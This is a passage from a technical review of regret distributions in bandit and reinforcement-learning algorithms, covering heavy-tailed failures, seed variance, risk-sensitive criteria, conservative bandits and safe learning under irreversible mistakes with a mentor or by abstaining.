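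For UBEV, that probability can be tiny. With the Bernoulli arms that have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and δ = 0.01, the better arm's index falls below 0.5 if it fails 44 times in a row, and the algorithm will then almost certainly never play it again. The probability of such a streak is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is small enough to have practically no effect on average regret at ordinary horizons. But because this probability does not depend on the length of the run, average regret eventually becomes linear. Uniform-PAC controls mistakes of every size within a typical run, but like a high-probability regret bound, it leaves out a fraction δ of runs.

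### Regret tails in episodic learning

A bound on the full regret tail appeared only recently. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, describe their result as the first on regret concentration in episodic reinforcement learning, and there seems to be little other work on the question. They analyse a version of UCBVI with a bonus proportional to

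√((0.5S log 2 + μK^α) / n),

where μ is positive and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast exploration grows with the number of episodes. In the usual bonus, a logarithm takes the place of K^α.

Their bounds require a positive gap, defined as the smallest loss, over all states and steps, from taking a suboptimal action once and acting optimally afterwards. Expected regret is then at most of order H³SA(S + K^α)/gap if α > 0. For regret x above this level, the table gives the order of the lower bound on −log P(R > x), omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

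| Number of episodes | Smaller x | Larger x | Boundary between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | x²/(H³K) | K^α | H^(3/2) · K^((1+α)/2) |
| Unknown | x²/(H³K) | (x/H)^α | H^((3−α)/(2−α)) · K^(1/(2−α)) |

The entries for larger x come from a failure of the confidence intervals. If every estimated transition probability is accurate to within its bonus, the algorithm can choose a suboptimal action only until that action's bonus becomes small compared with the gap, which limits the number of such choices. When the algorithm is given K, the probability that some estimate is off by more than its bonus is at most SAHK · exp(−2μK^α). When it isn't given K, its early bonuses are smaller, so the proof sets aside roughly the first x/H episodes, whose total regret is at most about x, and uses the larger bonuses that follow.

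The bandit results have no counterpart to the entries for smaller x. Regret counts a policy's mistakes in all the states it might reach, but the limit on suboptimal choices covers only the states it actually visits. The difference varies from run to run by order H^(3/2)√K.

For linear regret, both rows give a probability of about exp(−C·K^α), so the tail is light for every positive α, but expected regret can grow as K^α. Simchi-Levi and colleagues found the same tradeoff for bandits, where it is the best possible. Since these decision processes include Bernoulli bandits, that suggests no algorithm can improve the power of K in this bound without increasing expected regret. This too is a deduction, because Khodadadian and Moharrami prove only upper bounds.

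Like the bound for UCBVI, their bound becomes informative only after a very large number of episodes. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, a gap of 0.1 and α = 1/2, the bound on expected regret is of order 400,000√K. Even without the constants, this exceeds the largest possible regret until about 1.6 billion episodes.

They also prove similar tail bounds for optimistic Q-learning, which updates estimated action values directly instead of estimating transition probabilities. In this case the learner must know K, and the bound on expected regret grows as H⁶ instead of H³.

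### Differences between training runs

None of these theorems covers deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy or the values. But repeated training runs with identical settings can give very different results there too, a problem Henderson and colleagues drew attention to in 2018. In 2020, Chan and colleagues proposed reliability measures that include the average performance of the worst runs. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting a confidence interval for the mean of the middle half of the scores. That mean is less sensitive to extreme runs, which makes it a poor way to detect them.

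Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. For about two-thirds of the algorithm-task pairs, a standard test rejected the hypothesis that scores were normally distributed. On a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of PPO runs failed, and their scores fell outside the usual summary range of the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. For example, if 30% of runs score 0 and the rest score 800, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, so the range extends down only to 193.

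Tanaka and Mahmood measure variation as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentile scores, as a share of the possible range. On 21 tasks that all four algorithms they compared could learn reasonably well in their better runs, the average was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. TD-MPC2 and TD-MPC also learn a model of the environment. In the supervised learning experiments they ran for comparison, the figure was at most 5%.

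This variation is not evidence for Fan and Glynn's bandit theorem, which concerns algorithms that attain the lowest possible expected regret. Nobody has shown that PPO or SAC does anything comparable. The variation also has different causes, since runs start from different random network weights and process their data in different random orders, and small differences can grow during training. Poor exploration may contribute to some failures, but a 30% failure rate is more typical of greedy choice than of an optimized algorithm, whose failures become rarer as the horizon grows. To test for a heavy tail, researchers would have to measure how the failure rate changes with training length.

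Runs can differ even without exploration. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and cannot choose what to try. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measured how much results varied between seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, for four offline algorithms that learn to reach specified goals. The average variance of the success rate was between 0.001 and 0.006, or a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. The paper calls this variation small, but none of it can come from an algorithm abandoning a good action too early. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs of a simulated hovering task with the same seed produced identical policies, while the final scores of five runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of about 7% of their mean.

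Many experiments use too few runs to measure such differences. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two reward objectives. For one objective, the measured effect was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so even its sign depended on the seed. *CRAX* (2026) compared results from 3 and 20 seeds on eight safety-related tasks. On two, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds because the first three runs happened to agree. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, it takes about 100 seeds per version to establish a gain of 2 percentage points and 16 to establish a gain of 5.

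These run counts are for comparing averages, and detecting rare failures requires far more runs. If an algorithm fails in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will include no failures. If it fails in 1 in 10,000 runs, that chance is 99%.

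## Which guarantee suits a learner that must avoid disastrous runs

Expected regret suits someone who runs an algorithm many times and adds up the losses. Suppose a website runs a million independent tests of 10,000 rounds each, with a gap of 0.5, and one test in 10,000 gets stuck on the worse arm. The ordinary tests lose about 37 each, or 37 million in total. The hundred or so stuck tests lose 5,000 each, or about 500,000 in total. With so many independent tests, the website's total loss will almost certainly be within 0.3% of 37.5 million.

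That figure already includes the rare failures, which make up little more than 1% of it. Ignoring constants, making them rarer by raising Fan and Glynn's exploration parameter b to 0.25 would add about 9 million to the total and remove only 450,000. Minimising expected regret is also equivalent to maximising expected total reward, as Panda and Agrawal note.

Expected regret can be a reasonable criterion even for someone who runs the algorithm only once. If harm is proportional to loss, so that losing 5,000 is 5,000 times as bad for her as losing 1, she should accept a certain loss of at most 1 to remove a 1-in-5,000 chance of losing 5,000. The algorithm with the lowest expected regret is then her best choice, however heavy its tail.

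### One run, or many runs with the same flaw

For most people, losses beyond a certain size do disproportionate harm. A seller with savings of 1,000 can absorb a regret of 37 or even 100, but a regret of 5,000 puts her out of business. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* compares designing an algorithm for expected regret alone to choosing a portfolio for expected return alone. An investor can spread her money over many assets, but the seller has only one run, so no other runs can make up for a bad one.

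Running many copies helps only if they fail independently. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting stuck and losing 5,000. If the copies are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gets stuck, and very little chance that several do. If they all learn from the same early rewards, they get stuck together, and the company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5 million. The average loss from stuck copies is 500 in both cases.

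Copies can also share a wrong assumption about the noise. If the true variance is twice what UCB assumes, stuck copies are several hundred times more common, and adding more copies does not reduce the fraction that get stuck. The company still incurs the average loss, but that average is higher than the one it calculated from the theorem.

### When harm grows faster than regret

Suppose harm grows with the square of regret, so the operator wants low average squared regret. Take two Gaussian arms with variance 1, a gap of 0.5 and T = 1,000,000. Typical regret is 4 log T, or about 55, and its square is about 3,000. If linear regret has a probability of 1/T, ignoring constants, one run in a million has a regret of 500,000. Squared, that is 250 billion, which adds 250,000 to the average.

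The same failure adds only 0.5 to expected regret, so it accounts for less than 1% of average regret but nearly 99% of average squared regret. The best amount of exploration also depends on which average the learner is meant to minimize. Setting b to 0.5 raises typical regret from 55 to 83, which makes expected regret worse. But it lowers the probability of linear regret to about one in a billion and reduces average squared regret from about 253,000 to about 7,000.

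The ignored constants matter here. The earlier method of estimating stuck runs implies that UCB gets stuck on this problem in about 6 runs in a billion, which adds only about 1,600 to average squared regret. At 10 million rounds, stuck runs would add more than ordinary ones, about 12,000 compared with 4,200 from typical regret. This happens much sooner if the noise model is wrong. If the true variance is 2 instead of the assumed 1, stuck runs add at least 6 million at 1 million rounds.

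Fan and Glynn count this sensitivity as a separate kind of fragility, because a small change of objective makes an optimized algorithm look far worse. They note that an operator averse to high regret would naturally want to minimise the average of R(T)^p for some p above 1. Under an optimized algorithm, this average grows as a power of T.

### Alternatives to the average

An operator who worries about bad runs can ask for several other guarantees. They differ in how much they reveal about the rarest failures.

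| Guarantee | What it limits | What the operator must supply | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | Average loss over all runs | A noise model | Allows a 1/x tail |
| Quantile of regret | Loss in all but a fraction δ of runs | δ, usually before the run | No limit in the remaining runs |
| Bound for every δ | Probability of every size of loss | A noise model, but no δ | Ordinary regret of order √T if the tail is light |
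| Higher moment | Average of regret to the power p | p | About p times the usual exploration |
| Conditional value-at-risk | Average loss over the worst fraction q of runs | q | Allows a 1/x tail if q is fixed |
| Floor under total reward | Loss relative to a known policy | A safe policy and its margin | Regret can still be linear |

A quantile of regret is easy to understand but does not depend on how large regret gets beyond it. With a gap of 0.5 and T = 10,000, the normal approximation puts the 99% quantile at about 77, which barely changes whether one run in 10,000 gets stuck on a suboptimal arm or none does. A Uniform-PAC guarantee in episodic learning has a similar limitation because it excludes a fraction δ of runs.

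Conditional value-at-risk does count the excluded runs. In the same example, the worst 1% of runs lose about 83 on average if none gets stuck. If one run in 10,000 gets stuck, such runs make up a hundredth of the worst 1%, and the average rises to about 130. When the average covers the worst fraction q of runs, a rare failure has 1/q times the weight it has in expected regret.

Bounding conditional value-at-risk, the average regret over the worst fraction q of runs, does not rule out a heavy tail if q is fixed. Since regret is never negative, this average cannot exceed expected regret divided by q. An algorithm with logarithmic expected regret therefore has logarithmic conditional value-at-risk for any fixed q, even if the probability of regret above x falls only as 1/x. To rule out such a tail with this measure, an operator has to make q smaller as the horizon T grows. In the example, the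 average loss over the worst 1/T of runs is about 5,000.

Limiting a higher moment of regret forces a lighter tail. Suppose average squared regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in a class. Markov's inequality, applied to squared regret, then bounds the probability of linear regret by about 1/T². By Fan and Glynn's trade-off, a tail this light requires at least twice the Lai-Robbins number of plays of each worse arm. Likewise, limiting the p-th moment requires at least p times that number, which their modified KL-UCB achieves with b = p − 1.

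The most informative guarantee bounds regret at every confidence level 1 − δ, or equivalently bounds the probability that regret exceeds x for every x. An operator can use it to calculate limits on all quantiles, moments and worst-case averages of regret, but these limits will be loose if the constants in the bound are loose.

### A floor relative to a known policy

Sometimes the operator already has an acceptable policy and mainly wants to avoid doing worse. In 2016, Wu and colleagues studied this problem as conservative bandits, where the learner's reward has to stay above a baseline set by the existing policy.

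For example, suppose a seller's current price earns 0.5 per customer on average, other prices earn between 0 and 1, and she wants at least 90% of what the current price would have earned. After nine customers at the current price, her expected earnings are 4.5. That is also 90% of what the current price would be expected to earn from ten customers, so she can try a new price on the tenth even if it earns nothing. If the new price does well, its earnings allow further trials. If she wanted at least 99%, she could not try a new price until the 100th customer.

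*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) identifies two assumptions that this approach generally needs. The loss in any single round must be bounded, and the existing policy must clear the floor by a known margin. The resulting bounds usually get worse in inverse proportion to the margin. In the seller's case, the margin is 0.05 per customer for the 90% floor and 0.005 for the 99% floor, so early exploration is ten times slower with the 99% floor.

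A floor suits someone who fears losing what she has more than missing an improvement. It does not limit regret in the usual sense. Suppose the current price earns 0.5 per customer and another would earn 0.9. If the seller abandons the better price after a few poor results, she can stay above the floor forever by charging the current price. Her regret is then 0.4 per customer, even though she is never worse off than before.

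### Risky rewards and risky runs

Research on risk-averse bandits mostly changes the definition of the best arm, for example by ranking arms by a combination of mean and variance or by the conditional value-at-risk of their rewards. Fan and Glynn see their results as a motivation for this work, but it mostly addresses a different risk, because a heavy regret tail does not come from choosing an arm with risky rewards.

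Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0 or 2.2 with equal probability. The second arm has the higher mean, 1.1, but a risk-averse operator may prefer the first. Over 10,000 rounds, the second arm's total reward averages 11,000 with a standard deviation of 110, so it is almost certain to exceed the first arm's 10,000. The variation matters much more if each reward goes to a different person, because someone who gets 0 does not benefit from another person's 2.2.

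An algorithm that ranks the arms by their means can stop pulling the second arm after a few early zeros and lose 1,000 over the run. Ranking them by another criterion does not prevent this failure, because a risk-averse algorithm can also stop pulling the arm that its criterion ranks highest under the true distributions. Someone concerned about both risks has to choose a criterion for the arms and also limit the tail of the regret under that criterion.

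### A trial with two treatments

Panda and Agrawal point out that in a clinical trial, a run with very high regret may mean that many patients receive the worse treatment. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients, and the two treatments have recovery rates of 60% and 50%. If the researchers give each treatment to half the patients, then on average 50 fewer recover than if everyone had received the better one, and this expected loss is the same every time the trial is run.

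At the Lai-Robbins rate, a bandit algorithm would give about 340 patients the worse treatment, and about 34 fewer patients would recover than if everyone had received the better one. In one trial in 10,000, the better treatment fails in all of its first ten patients. KL-UCB then gives nearly everyone else the worse treatment, and almost 100 fewer patients recover.

A health service that oversees thousands of trials has good reason to prefer the bandit algorithm, because it produces about 16 more recoveries per trial and each recovery matters as much in a disastrous trial as in an ordinary one. Even a failed trial is only about twice as bad as an even split, because the small number of patients limits the losses from the truncated Cauchy tail.

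A committee responsible for one trial may still want a firm limit on how many of its patients receive the worse treatment. An even split provides one, because that number is always 500. If one treatment is the current standard and its recovery rate is well known, the committee may prefer a floor relative to standard care, which it can set without knowing how good the new treatment is.

The trial's result also affects later patients. If it leads doctors to give 100,000 of them the worse treatment, 10,000 fewer recover, a hundred times the loss within the failed trial. An even split does not remove this danger, because the worse treatment still comes out ahead in about 7 evenly split trials in 10,000, by the normal approximation. To make that error rarer, researchers need more data on both treatments, so more patients in the trial receive the worse one.

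### Mistakes with no recovery

All these criteria can treat a death as one failure among many, which later recoveries can offset. Most regret bounds rely on a similar assumption, that the gaps between arms are bounded. Playing a terrible arm once then adds only a limited amount to the regret, so the learner can safely try every arm at least once.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate what happens without this assumption in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, using a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which. It has to guess, so on at least one of the two versions of the problem it chooses the wrong action with probability at least 1/2. More exploration does not help, because trying the wrong action even once leads to low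 reward forever.

Theorists usually exclude problems in which a mistake can trap the learner permanently. Some assume that the learner returns to the start after every episode, and others that it can reach any state from any other. A third approach compares the learner with the best policy from whatever state the learner has reached. By that measure, a learner trapped where every action is equally bad has no further regret.

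### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the learner a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI system. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what she would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

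Regret in this model is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. It has to go to zero as T grows, while the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds. This requirement is much stricter than an ordinary regret bound. The learner's survival probability is the product of its payoffs, so if they fall short of 1 by a total of S, that probability is at most exp(−S). A total shortfall of log T would be excellent expected regret in a bandit, but here it would leave a survival probability of at most 1/T.

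With the product objective, the learner still minimises an expected value, but the loss being averaged is 1 if there is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so a good result in one round cannot compensate for a fatal one in another. Defenders of expected regret could accept this without giving up their main argument, because averaging is appropriate once the quantity being averaged measures the actual harm.

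The learner also needs a way to apply advice to new inputs. Plaut and his co-authors assume that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as safe for a similar one, which they call local generalization. The additional risk is at most L times the distance between the inputs, for some constant L.

Even with this assumption, they prove that occasional help is not enough in general. If the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that in the worst case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would avoid. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and chooses the safe action for each independently, so advice about one section gives no information about the others.

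For example, suppose there are a million rounds, L = 1, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are 10,000 sections. If the learner asks 1,000 times, at least 9,000 sections receive no advice, and it has to guess in about 900,000 rounds. Half the guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the risks from 450,000 wrong guesses add up to 11.25. The learner's probability of survival is about exp(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 1.

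The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. To limit the number of mistakes, the algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and reduces it when that policy disagrees with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help in randomly chosen rounds to update these weights. To limit how dangerous each mistake is, it also asks for help before taking an action that the mentor has not chosen for any earlier input close enough to the current one.

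With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes, each with an added risk of at most 0.0001, for a total of about 0.01. The learner asks for help about 100,000 times. The method does much worse when inputs have more dimensions, because fewer inputs are close to earlier ones. With ten dimensions, the bounds allow about 720,000 requests for help and an added risk of about 0.5.

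The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is, because a learner that matches a careless mentor can still cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to pursue an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

### Earning reward as well as staying safe

A learner could avoid every catastrophe and still achieve very little. The 2025 paper therefore extends the method to decision processes in which some actions are irreversible and the learner is never reset. It compares the total rewards of the learner and the mentor when each runs separately from the same starting state. A learner that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven falls further behind in every later round.

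The proof splits the regret into the part from reaching worse states than the mentor and the part from choosing worse actions in the states the learner reaches. If each round's reward is between 0 and 1, one irreversible mistake can reduce total reward by at most about T. A learner whose total added risk is at most r therefore loses at most about rT in expectation.

With n-dimensional states, the regret and the number of requests for help over T rounds are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors and problem-dependent constants. Both go to zero as a share of T as T grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each is about 32,000 over a million rounds in one dimension and 530,000 in ten.

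The result shows that learning is possible despite irreversible mistakes, but it does not guarantee that such mistakes are extremely rare. If one wrong action adds T to the regret, an expected regret of 32,000 over T = 1,000,000 rounds still allows that action in about 3% of runs. Plaut and colleagues do not consider their algorithm ready for practical use. It can require a lot of computation, and it has to measure exactly how far a new state is from earlier ones. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem.

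### Abstaining when no one can help

Liaw and Plaut consider a learner without a mentor. In each round it can follow an existing policy or abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The learner knows that the policy works for familiar inputs, meaning those close to a reference point, and that the policy's average reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

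Such a learner must be cautious when inputs can be so extreme that their average distance from the reference point is infinite. In that case, there is a reward function for which any algorithm that always follows the policy in the first round has infinite expected regret. An algorithm that begins by trying every action fails in this way before it has learned anything.

Liaw and Plaut prove that even a cautious algorithm cannot guarantee regret below order T if every input is at a distance of T. The policy might give a reward of 1 each time or about −LT. A learner that tries it once could lose about LT, while one that never tries it could miss T in rewards.

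For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the algorithm abstains whenever the distance is greater than about log T. It divides the remaining region into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the data show that it does harm there. With L = 1 and T = 1,000,000, the average reward in this region is never much below −14, so the learner can tolerate a few bad results in each cell. The algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of inputs, although the proven bound is still above T at this horizon.

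The algorithm has to know L, the noise level and the horizon. It also learns by making harmful but survivable mistakes, so it cannot learn this way if even the mildest mistake is fatal. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is permanently catastrophic, because any single loss becomes small compared with T in a long enough run. They suggest studying decision processes with inescapable states, where a longer run would not help.
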